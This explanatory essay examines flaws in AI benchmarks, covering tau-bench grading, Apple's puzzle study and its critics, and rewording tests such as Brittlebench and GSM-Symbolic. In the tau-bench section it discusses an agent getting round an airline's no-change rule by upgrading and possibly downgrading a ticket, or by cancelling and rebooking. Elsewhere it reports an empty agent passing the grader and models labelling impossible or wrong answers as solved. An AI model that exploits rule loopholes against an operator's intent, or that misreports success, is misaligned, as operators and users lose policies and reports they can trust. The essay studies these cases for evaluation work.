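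$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 5.0\, s$$

This allows a wide range of answers when results vary from run to run. But if the code gives the same result every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so the grader was strictest on the papers that reproduced most reliably. Anthropic mentions a correctly rounded answer of "96.12" that failed because the grader expected "96.124991…".

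These faults did little visible harm when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, since most failures then were real. As agents improved, bad grading caused a growing share of the remaining failures. Kapoor also found that Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a method the benchmark's makers hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong.

### The basic economy ticket

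Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in 2024. The agent being tested talks to a customer played by a second language model, uses software tools to look up and change records, and must follow a written company policy. The first version covered an airline and a shop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer in using them.

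*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the grader for the airline and retail tasks checks whether the database ended up in the right state and whether the agent told the customer the required facts.

In one task, an airline customer wants to change a flight but holds a basic economy ticket, which the policy says can't be moved to another flight. To pass, the agent must refuse. But the policy also lets any passenger change cabin, and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used these rules to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and the grader marked this as a failure.

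Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". There is a good case for this, since the agent broke no written rule, the customer got the new flight, and the airline got the higher fare. A helpful employee at a check-in desk might well suggest the same thing. On this view, the model served the customer's needs by using an option that the benchmark's makers had overlooked in their own policy.

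Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's longer test report on the model, expresses more doubt and describes a gap between following the letter of an instruction and its spirit. An airline selling cheap tickets that can't be changed presumably wants passengers who need flexibility to pay for it. The upgrade respects that aim if the customer keeps the more expensive ticket. But the system card notes that the agent could also downgrade the ticket afterwards, leaving the customer with a changed basic economy booking, which the rule was meant to prevent. The model's second route was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

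The model's reasoning supports both readings. It was trying to follow the rules, since it looked for a path "within the policy", but it also called a customer's bereavement "heartbreaking" and was evidently looking for a way to avoid saying no. The behavior stopped when Anthropic's testers added a sentence saying that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification. This suggests that the model would respect the airline's intention once told of it, but doesn't show that it could have inferred the intention without help, as an experienced employee probably would. I would give credit for the plain upgrade but not for the version with the downgrade, though the benchmark's policy doesn't settle the matter.

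### An agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty replies on tau-bench's airline tasks. The benchmark deliberately includes requests that an agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. Because empty replies never change the database, the agent scored 38% on the airline set, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

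Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks ask for information, and the grader searches the agent's reply for the expected text. An agent that pasted the whole database into its reply would pass those tasks too.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That is true of the empty agent, whose real ability is zero, but it doesn't mean every airline score was 38 points too high. A good agent would deserve its pass because it would look up the ticket, find the rule and decline. The result shows that a score in the thirties was no evidence of skill.

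Repeating the test wouldn't expose the empty agent either. For customer service, Anthropic favours a measure that counts a task as solved only if several attempts all succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt would pass three in a row only 42% of the time. The empty agent passes the same tasks on every attempt, so the stricter measure would increase its lead over a working agent that sometimes fails.

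### One expected database

Both errors come from the same comparison. Let $D_0$ and $D$ be the database before and after the conversation, and let $D^*$ be the version stored as the answer. Leaving aside the required facts, the agent passes if $D = D^*$. If the agent should refuse the request, $D^* = D_0$.

The grader doesn't check the steps an agent took, so it can't distinguish some correct behavior from failure. An agent that checks the booking, explains the rule and declines gets the same result as one that never replies, because both leave the database unchanged ($D = D_0$). The grader also can't distinguish an agent that upgrades the ticket with the customer's consent from one that ignores the policy altogether, because both change the database. If the task lists no required facts, an agent that never replies passes the task that Opus 4.5 failed.

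The two errors need different repairs. A grader could avoid many false fails by accepting several final databases. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found an airline task in which the passenger could properly end up with either no checked bags or three free ones, but the answer key allowed only the first. A longer list would not catch the empty agent, because $D_0$ is an acceptable result when the customer asks for something forbidden. To catch it, the grader has to check that the agent explained the refusal, or the benchmark has to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows and give credit only to agents that get both right.

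Many of the stored answers were also wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task. One retail answer exchanged an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. One airline answer gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. The team estimated that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

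Correcting the airline tasks changed the ranking of the three models tested. GPT-5 rose from last place to first, with its score going from 45.3% to 78.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. These are averages of three runs on only 50 tasks, so the smaller gaps mean little, but GPT-5's gain of more than 33 points is hard to attribute to chance.

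Correcting an answer key can make a test easier or harder to pass by doing nothing. For the $150 certificate, the corrected answer leaves the database unchanged, so the empty agent now passes a task it used to fail. In another task, the old key had no actions and the new one requires a cancellation, so the empty agent now fails.

Sierra's next version, tau3-bench, came out in March 2026 with fixes from outside contributors, according to Barres. In October, *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, still described some tau-bench tasks as unsolvable or having no single correct answer.

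### What transcripts can correct

A transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's messages, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic advises against taking any score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. A reader can see at once that an agent never replied, or that "96.12" is the right number. The article also mentions METR tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models lost marks for following the instructions.

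Reading transcripts can also show that a model's apparent improvement is overstated. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to report that a new model was much better than its predecessor. The transcripts showed that the new model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Most of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra repaired the defect.

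Reading transcripts is slow, though, and tired reviewers are inconsistent, so testers have to choose which ones to read. Failures are the natural choice, and Kapoor recommends manually checking a benchmark's last unsolved tasks, where grading bugs are common. But checking failures alone can only raise the score, because it leaves false passes uncorrected.

The bias is worse if testers do this for only one model. Suppose two models each solve 80 tasks out of 100, and the grader wrongly fails 10 of those and wrongly passes 5 of the other 20. Both models score 75. If a company then reviews its own model's failures and correctly restores the 10 lost marks, its model leads 85 to 75, even though both solved the same number of tasks.

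Some of the published corrections have this weakness. Kapoor's post gives a corrected CORE-Bench score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The tip came from Anthropic, which makes both, although Kapoor's own team verified the answers. Anthropic also wrote its own version of the airline tasks, correcting the policy loopholes and other faults, and published results for three Claude models. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had tied at about 70% on the original tasks, where Cuadron and colleagues had put the ceiling. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by 87.8% to 77.4%. The ceiling had probably hidden a real difference, but we can't use the new scores to compare Claude with other companies' models, which might have gained as much. Anthropic did submit its fixes to the benchmark's makers, and it advised against using the airline section to compare models. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, it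 also applied its more lenient grading to GPT-5, whose score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%.

The Princeton team has since treated all agents alike on tau-bench. *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 the team deleted a whole set of results after finding that the harness had contained examples from the test. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains that for its later airline rankings the team dropped 24 of the 50 tasks because of wrong answers, contradictions with the policy or unclear instructions, and recalculated every agent's score on the other 26. This avoids favouring any agent but leaves a very small test. If an agent tries each of the 26 tasks once and scores 80%, the 95% interval extends about 15 points on either side.

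## The Illusion of Thinking: grading puzzles that were too long or had no solution

In June 2025 a team at Apple used four classic puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. Such puzzles seem to avoid the trouble that tau-bench had with airline policies and answer keys, because their rules are short and a program can check every move. The models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and others needed answers longer than the models could write. Both faults were real, but they affected only the larger puzzles, and the models had already begun failing on smaller ones.

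### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles as an alternative to mathematics exams, whose questions may be in the models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. A tester can also make a puzzle harder without changing its rules.

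In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a single row have to swap sides. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target arrangement. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

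The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long reasoning, plus OpenAI's o3-mini. It ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A simulator then played through the model's list of moves and marked the answer wrong if any move was illegal or the final position was incorrect.

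On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In River Crossing, most models' accuracy collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 boat trips to solve.

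### Why the Apple team doubted the models' reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving ability. Their best evidence is that the errors came early. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the model could have run out of tokens. The models also wrote shorter reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, though they had plenty of tokens left. The length of a solution was a poor guide to its difficulty, since Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. The team suggested that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web, so the models had fewer solutions to learn from.

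"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports a test in which the prompt included the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. Following a method should take less effort than working one out, so a model that had failed only because it lacked the method should have done better. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Critics replied that the models had probably memorized the famous Tower of Hanoi algorithm already, so supplying it gave them nothing new. The team therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. But the algorithm it supplied for that puzzle simply tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still has to do the whole search, so the second test is weak evidence of whether models can follow a short procedure. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the models knew the method but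 could not carry it out reliably.

Some readers drew a broader conclusion. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in *Communications of the ACM*, said the study showed that even the newest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

### From 31 moves to 32,767

To move $n$ disks, a player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

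$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes 10 tokens per move, an estimate that a critic of the study checked with OpenAI's tokenizer. The last two columns give the chance of a flawless list if every move is equally likely to be right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
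|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A complete list of moves fits within the 64,000-token limit for at most 12 disks. Fifteen disks would need about five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed every size above 12 from the study. Even 12 may be too many, because models were told to include the complete list in their working as well as in the answer, and two copies come to 81,900 tokens. However, models mostly left the list out of their working.

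The limit doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes only 2,550 tokens, but small errors might. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accuracy would decline gradually if models were reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But under the same paper's formula, which I used for the last two columns, a constant 1% error rate per move cuts the chance of success from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even if a model works the same way at every puzzle size.

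Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well. If "nearly perfect" with five disks means at least 95%, the same error rate would give at least 66% with eight, and the models did far worse than that. They must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

The team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and the model failed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out bad luck in sampling as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without randomness.

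### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) answered the study on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most serious objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple's team had given the boat three seats in all the larger puzzles, but six or more pairs cannot cross with only three seats. The simulator accepted only a list of trips that got everyone across, so every possible answer to these puzzles scored zero, whether it included an illegal trip or proved the crossing impossible.

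Lawsen writes that models lost marks for recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model doing this. The zeros on these items are uninformative. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped the items, explaining that the task becomes a different kind of puzzle once it needs a four-seat boat. They also point out that most models had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen also argued that models were shortening their answers on purpose. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model working on Tower of Hanoi wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The simulator requires every move, so it would score this answer like any other failure. The prompt did ask for the complete list, so an incomplete one deserves to fail, but that failure is weak evidence of a breakdown in reasoning because the model may know how to continue.

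Nobody has established how many of the failures Apple recorded were shortened answers. Lawsen gives one quotation but no count. Apple's team also filtered out replies that didn't follow the requested format, so some shortened answers may never have been scored. Shortening can't explain an illegal move at step 40 when the list of moves continues past that step.

To separate knowing the method from writing out the moves, Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no percentages and admits running too few trials for a proper statistical sample. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues object that allowing code would not show whether a model can carry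 out the steps itself. Both tests are reasonable, but a model can pass one and fail the other because they measure different abilities.

A smaller objection was that the Blocks World prompt called for the minimum number of moves, while the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instruction may have done extra work for no credit. The revised study prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

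The reply also had serious faults. Its first version assumed that models wrote out the full list again at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. That put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers objected, and the limit moved to 12 or 13 disks, too high to explain the collapse. The corrected version relies instead on the claim that models choose to stop early. The withdrawn estimate still appears in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), released four months later.

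Lawsen credits Claude Opus with writing most of the paper. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen later described it as "obvious satire" that readers had taken seriously. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, dismissed the paper as an error-ridden joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the river crossings were impossible whatever Lawsen intended, as Kellogg notes.

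### Solvable crossings and shorter answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For River Crossing, they used only solvable cases. Up to $2k-1$ pairs can cross in a boat with $k$ seats if $k$ is at most three, and any number can cross if the boat has four seats.

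Gemini reliably solved the four-seat puzzle with as many as 100 pairs. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 99 trips over and 98 back. The plan needs almost no search, but Gemini still had to write out nearly 200 trips without a mistake, so it could handle a list of that length.

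The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple's team had used for three pairs. The failure at three pairs was therefore probably a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

For Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but Gemini failed consistently from about eight disks on. This is the strongest evidence against the output limit as the cause of the failures. Mistakes could still have added up, because every batch has to be correct. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

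*BeyondBench* (2025) reports a failure that was not caused by a lack of output space. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and continued. At step 63, its output stated that all the disks were in place, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

A purpose-built system called MAKER has completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system must average fewer than one uncorrected mistake in about 1.5 million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which describes MAKER, attributes the failures of models working alone to a tendency to make errors even when the next step should be obvious. MAKER's success shows that engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts, though the model inside is no more reliable on its own.

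### Newer models and impossible problems

Utsho and colleagues extended the approach in April 2026 to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They again found that accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once puzzles exceeded a certain size.

Such puzzles still need careful grading. One of the nine, Boolean satisfiability, requires finding true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula hold. Random formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where roughly half have no solution. The grader gives credit only for a solution, so a tester has to remove the impossible formulas first or accept "none exists" as an answer. The published checker for Checker Jumping can instead pass an invalid solution, because it accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

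In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) directly tested whether current models notice that a problem is impossible. They gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, half of them with loads or speeds beyond the point of collapse, and let each model label its answer "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible problems in the main set and none of the 38 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 10 of the impossible problems and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected five. GPT-6-Luna rejected 29, but it also rejected or withheld answers on 18 of the possible ones, so its score on impossible problems alone would have been misleading.

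Poor arithmetic wasn't the reason, since in separate questions the models calculated the physical limits far more precisely than these problems required. In one reply, Opus 5 wrote that a beam's load was beyond the point of collapse, but still gave a value for the beam and labelled the problem "solved". Yang and Wang then asked it only whether the load or speed in each of 80 new designs was possible. It answered correctly for all 40 possible and all 40 impossible designs.

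A model can therefore recognize that a problem is impossible and still give an answer that doesn't show it. Apple's prompt asked for a list of trips and didn't mention that there might be no solution, so even the full replies might not show which models had noticed. A better test would mix possible and impossible crossings and ask separately whether each can be done. Neither of the 2026 studies ran GPT-6 or Opus 5.5 on Apple's puzzles.

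### Which failures remain

Grading explains all the zeros for River Crossing with six or more pairs, and the output limit is enough to explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks. With eight to 12 disks, some models may have failed only because they shortened their lists of moves. But the early illegal moves and Gemini's failures in small batches were the models' own mistakes.

The replies explain even less of what happened on short, solvable puzzles. Accuracy on Checker Jumping collapsed with four pieces on each side, which takes 24 moves. In one transcript that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tackled a river crossing with two pairs, which is solvable and too short for a token limit to matter. It repeatedly mistook safe positions for rule violations, then approved a plan that left one actor with the other's agent and declared the answer correct.

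These failures show that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably keep track of a position and check it against simple rules. That limitation matters for any long job done without tools, but it doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning at all. Someone who understands long multiplication would probably also slip somewhere in 255 steps without an eraser, and we would judge their understanding partly by whether they could find the mistake. Apple's simulator stopped at the first illegal move, so a model that slipped once could get the same score as one that had lost track of the puzzle.

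## Brittlebench: how scores move when questions are reworded

A brittleness test tries to change how a question is written without changing its difficulty, unlike Apple's puzzle tests, which the team made harder by adding disks or pairs. The tester misspells some words, rephrases a sentence or alters the layout, then compares a model's scores on the original and altered questions. The correct answers stay the same, so a large difference in scores suggests that the original score depended partly on something other than the ability being tested.

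### Fifteen changes to the same questions

*Brittlebench*, a study done at Meta by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (March 2026, revised October), tested eight models this way on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families.

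Some of the 15 changes affect single words by adding typos, dropping small words or inserting stray spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Other changes add text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional phrase. Brittlebench used GPT-4o to paraphrase each question. The table shows the average score on the original questions across the six benchmarks, and the difference in points after four of the changes.

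| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −9.3 |
| Quotation marks | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −6.7 | −21.6 |
| Persona | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +3.2 |

Claude and GPT-5 had to reply with a single letter, so the top row is not a fair ranking.

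Romanou and colleagues give the largest fall as 12% in their abstract and about 21% in their conclusion. The second figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, which dropped from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text. When the prompt also included solved examples, the same change lowered the model's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. A model that had only lost track of the subject would still score about 25% by guessing among the four options. The harness counted only answers inside a special tag, so the model probably often failed to put its answer there.

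The method used to get a model's answer can affect its score more than any rewording. On the original questions, Qwen3-32B scored 81.5% when it could reason before writing its answer, but 54.8% when the harness took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Brittlebench used the second method only for the open-weight models, and under it their scores fell by an average of about 1 to 3 points across all 15 changes.

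Of the changes, paraphrasing is the closest to what most people mean by rewording, and it hurt most models' scores the least. GPT-5 was an exception, losing up to 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to read than the original because it standardises the language. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found a larger effect, an average loss of 5 points across six models. But they used only 100 questions, and GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, gained 9 points.

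Brittlebench treated a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that failed this standard. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 94% of a smaller sample. But a question can keep its answer and still become harder. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, which would slow most human readers too.

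Some failures occurred mainly because models copied broken names from the question into their code, not because they misread the question. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which kept the intended logic but could not run.

### How rewording can account for half the variance

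Romanou and colleagues also report that rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question, and $P$ the version of it. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, averaged over versions. The second measures how much its answers to the same question vary from one version to another. Take a model that answers four questions in two versions each:

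| Question | Original | Reworded | Average | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right in half of the eight cases, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The average of the last column is 0.125, so rewording accounts for half the variance. This share measures how often individual answers flip. The model still scores 50% on both versions because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

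Guessing also produces a high share of variance attributed to rewording. If a model guesses afresh on every version of a four-option question, its average on each question settles near 25%. The averages then hardly differ between questions, so nearly all the variance is attributed to rewording. On MMLU and GPQA, rewording accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models now have similar knowledge of the material on these benchmarks and differ mainly in how consistently they answer. Guessing is another possible explanation, especially for the small models on GPQA's hard questions.

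The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter, of a smaller total, for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The team ran each version only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as an effect of wording. The figures are therefore upper limits for the alterations tested, and harsher alterations would raise them.

### Rankings, size and reasoning

A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change, even a swap between fifth and sixth place, and Romanou and colleagues don't report how often the leader changed. In their average scores without solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B led the six on the original questions and under 14 of the 15 alterations. It lost the lead to the smaller Qwen3-8B when spaces surrounded the text. But an average over six benchmarks can hide changes on individual ones.

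The team also measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the ranking stays the same. For typos it averaged 0.82, about what would result if three pairs of neighbours traded places. Line breaks lowered it to 0.63. Rankings can change much less when researchers write fresh questions, as the section on the ImageNet retest explains.

Larger models' scores were not consistently steadier. Quotation marks lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score much less than Llama 3.1 8B's, but among the Qwen models the middle size lost the most, 16.5 points against 7.2 for the 4B model and 4.6 for the 32B. Typos lowered all six models' scores by between 7 and 9.4 points, and the larger ones lost only slightly less.

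In a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, reasoning helped slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning throughout, so its results don't show how much its scores would drop if it reasoned more.

### GSM-Symbolic and the five small kiwis

An earlier paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), drew a much stronger conclusion from brittleness. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of GSM8K's school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Across the 25 models they tested, changing the names made little difference to scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. When both changed, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 87% to 79.1%, though GPT-4o's stayed at 95%. The team hypothesised that models copy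 reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

Scores fell most when the team added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80.7% to 18.0%.

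The evidence from changing the numbers in questions has since weakened. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of a 2025 critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a significant change in only eight. In four of those eight, the change was no longer significant once they allowed for the new questions having larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic explained part of the apparent brittleness. However, with only 100 original questions, their test could easily miss a real fall of a few points.

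Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had never released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With all 945 included, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be actually irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

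Newer models therefore seem to cope well with clearly irrelevant clauses, but so does GPT-4o, which lost 32 points in Apple's study, so newer models' improvements can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that many of Apple's clauses were ambiguous. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, and a reader may reasonably assume that the small kiwis should be left out of the count.

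If GPT-5.5 tends to classify irrelevant clauses as relevant, the filter will have removed the questions that mislead other models. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. With either selection, though, the losses were indistinguishable from zero. A sample of 117 is also small enough to miss a loss of a few points, but it is unlikely to miss a loss of 30.

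Some of the original errors were real mistakes. One of Apple's problems gives the current prices of a shopper's supplies, asks what the shopper should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

### High scores with part of the question missing

The reverse test removes information that a question needs and checks whether the score falls. It is especially useful for multimodal benchmarks, which combine text with images. If a question asks for the colour of the fire engine in a photograph, a model can choose "red" without the image. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions with the images and 50% without them. Guessing would give 25%, so only 20 of its 45 points above chance depend on the images. Rewording the questions would not reveal this, because the model could still infer "red" from "fire engine".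 RoBERTa's success on Winograd sentences that no longer made sense, described in the first section, came from similar clues.

A model can also fill in a missing part of a question because it has seen the question before. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told the models which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. GPT-4o reproduced it word for word 15.6% of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 21.4% of the time. Some wrong options are predictable, but rates this high suggest the models had seen many of the questions in training.

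Their other probe, which blanked out one word of each question, is less convincing because a fluent reader can fill many such gaps from context. GPT-4o restored the missing word 62.1% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model passed either probe, and they allowed partial matches for the options, so their overall rate of 72.5% is probably too high. DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the 513 words and scored only 29% on unaltered questions. They interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely.

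Even new questions may not reveal a narrow skill if they resemble the training questions closely enough. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train small models on either a benchmark's training questions or its test questions. One model scored 91.1% on GSM8K's test after practising on the training questions, and only slightly more, 91.8%, after practising on the test itself. In another experiment, a model trained on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems gained 17.5 percentage points on the most similar new problems and almost nothing on less similar ones. Each of these test sets had only 80 problems, but the 17.5-point gain still meant 14 more correct answers.

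### From brittleness to a lack of understanding

Under the working definition in the first section, understanding holds across changes of wording and includes noticing when a method does not apply. A model that subtracts small kiwis from a total does not meet this definition. Mirzadeh and colleagues made the stronger claim that such errors suggest models match patterns instead of reasoning.

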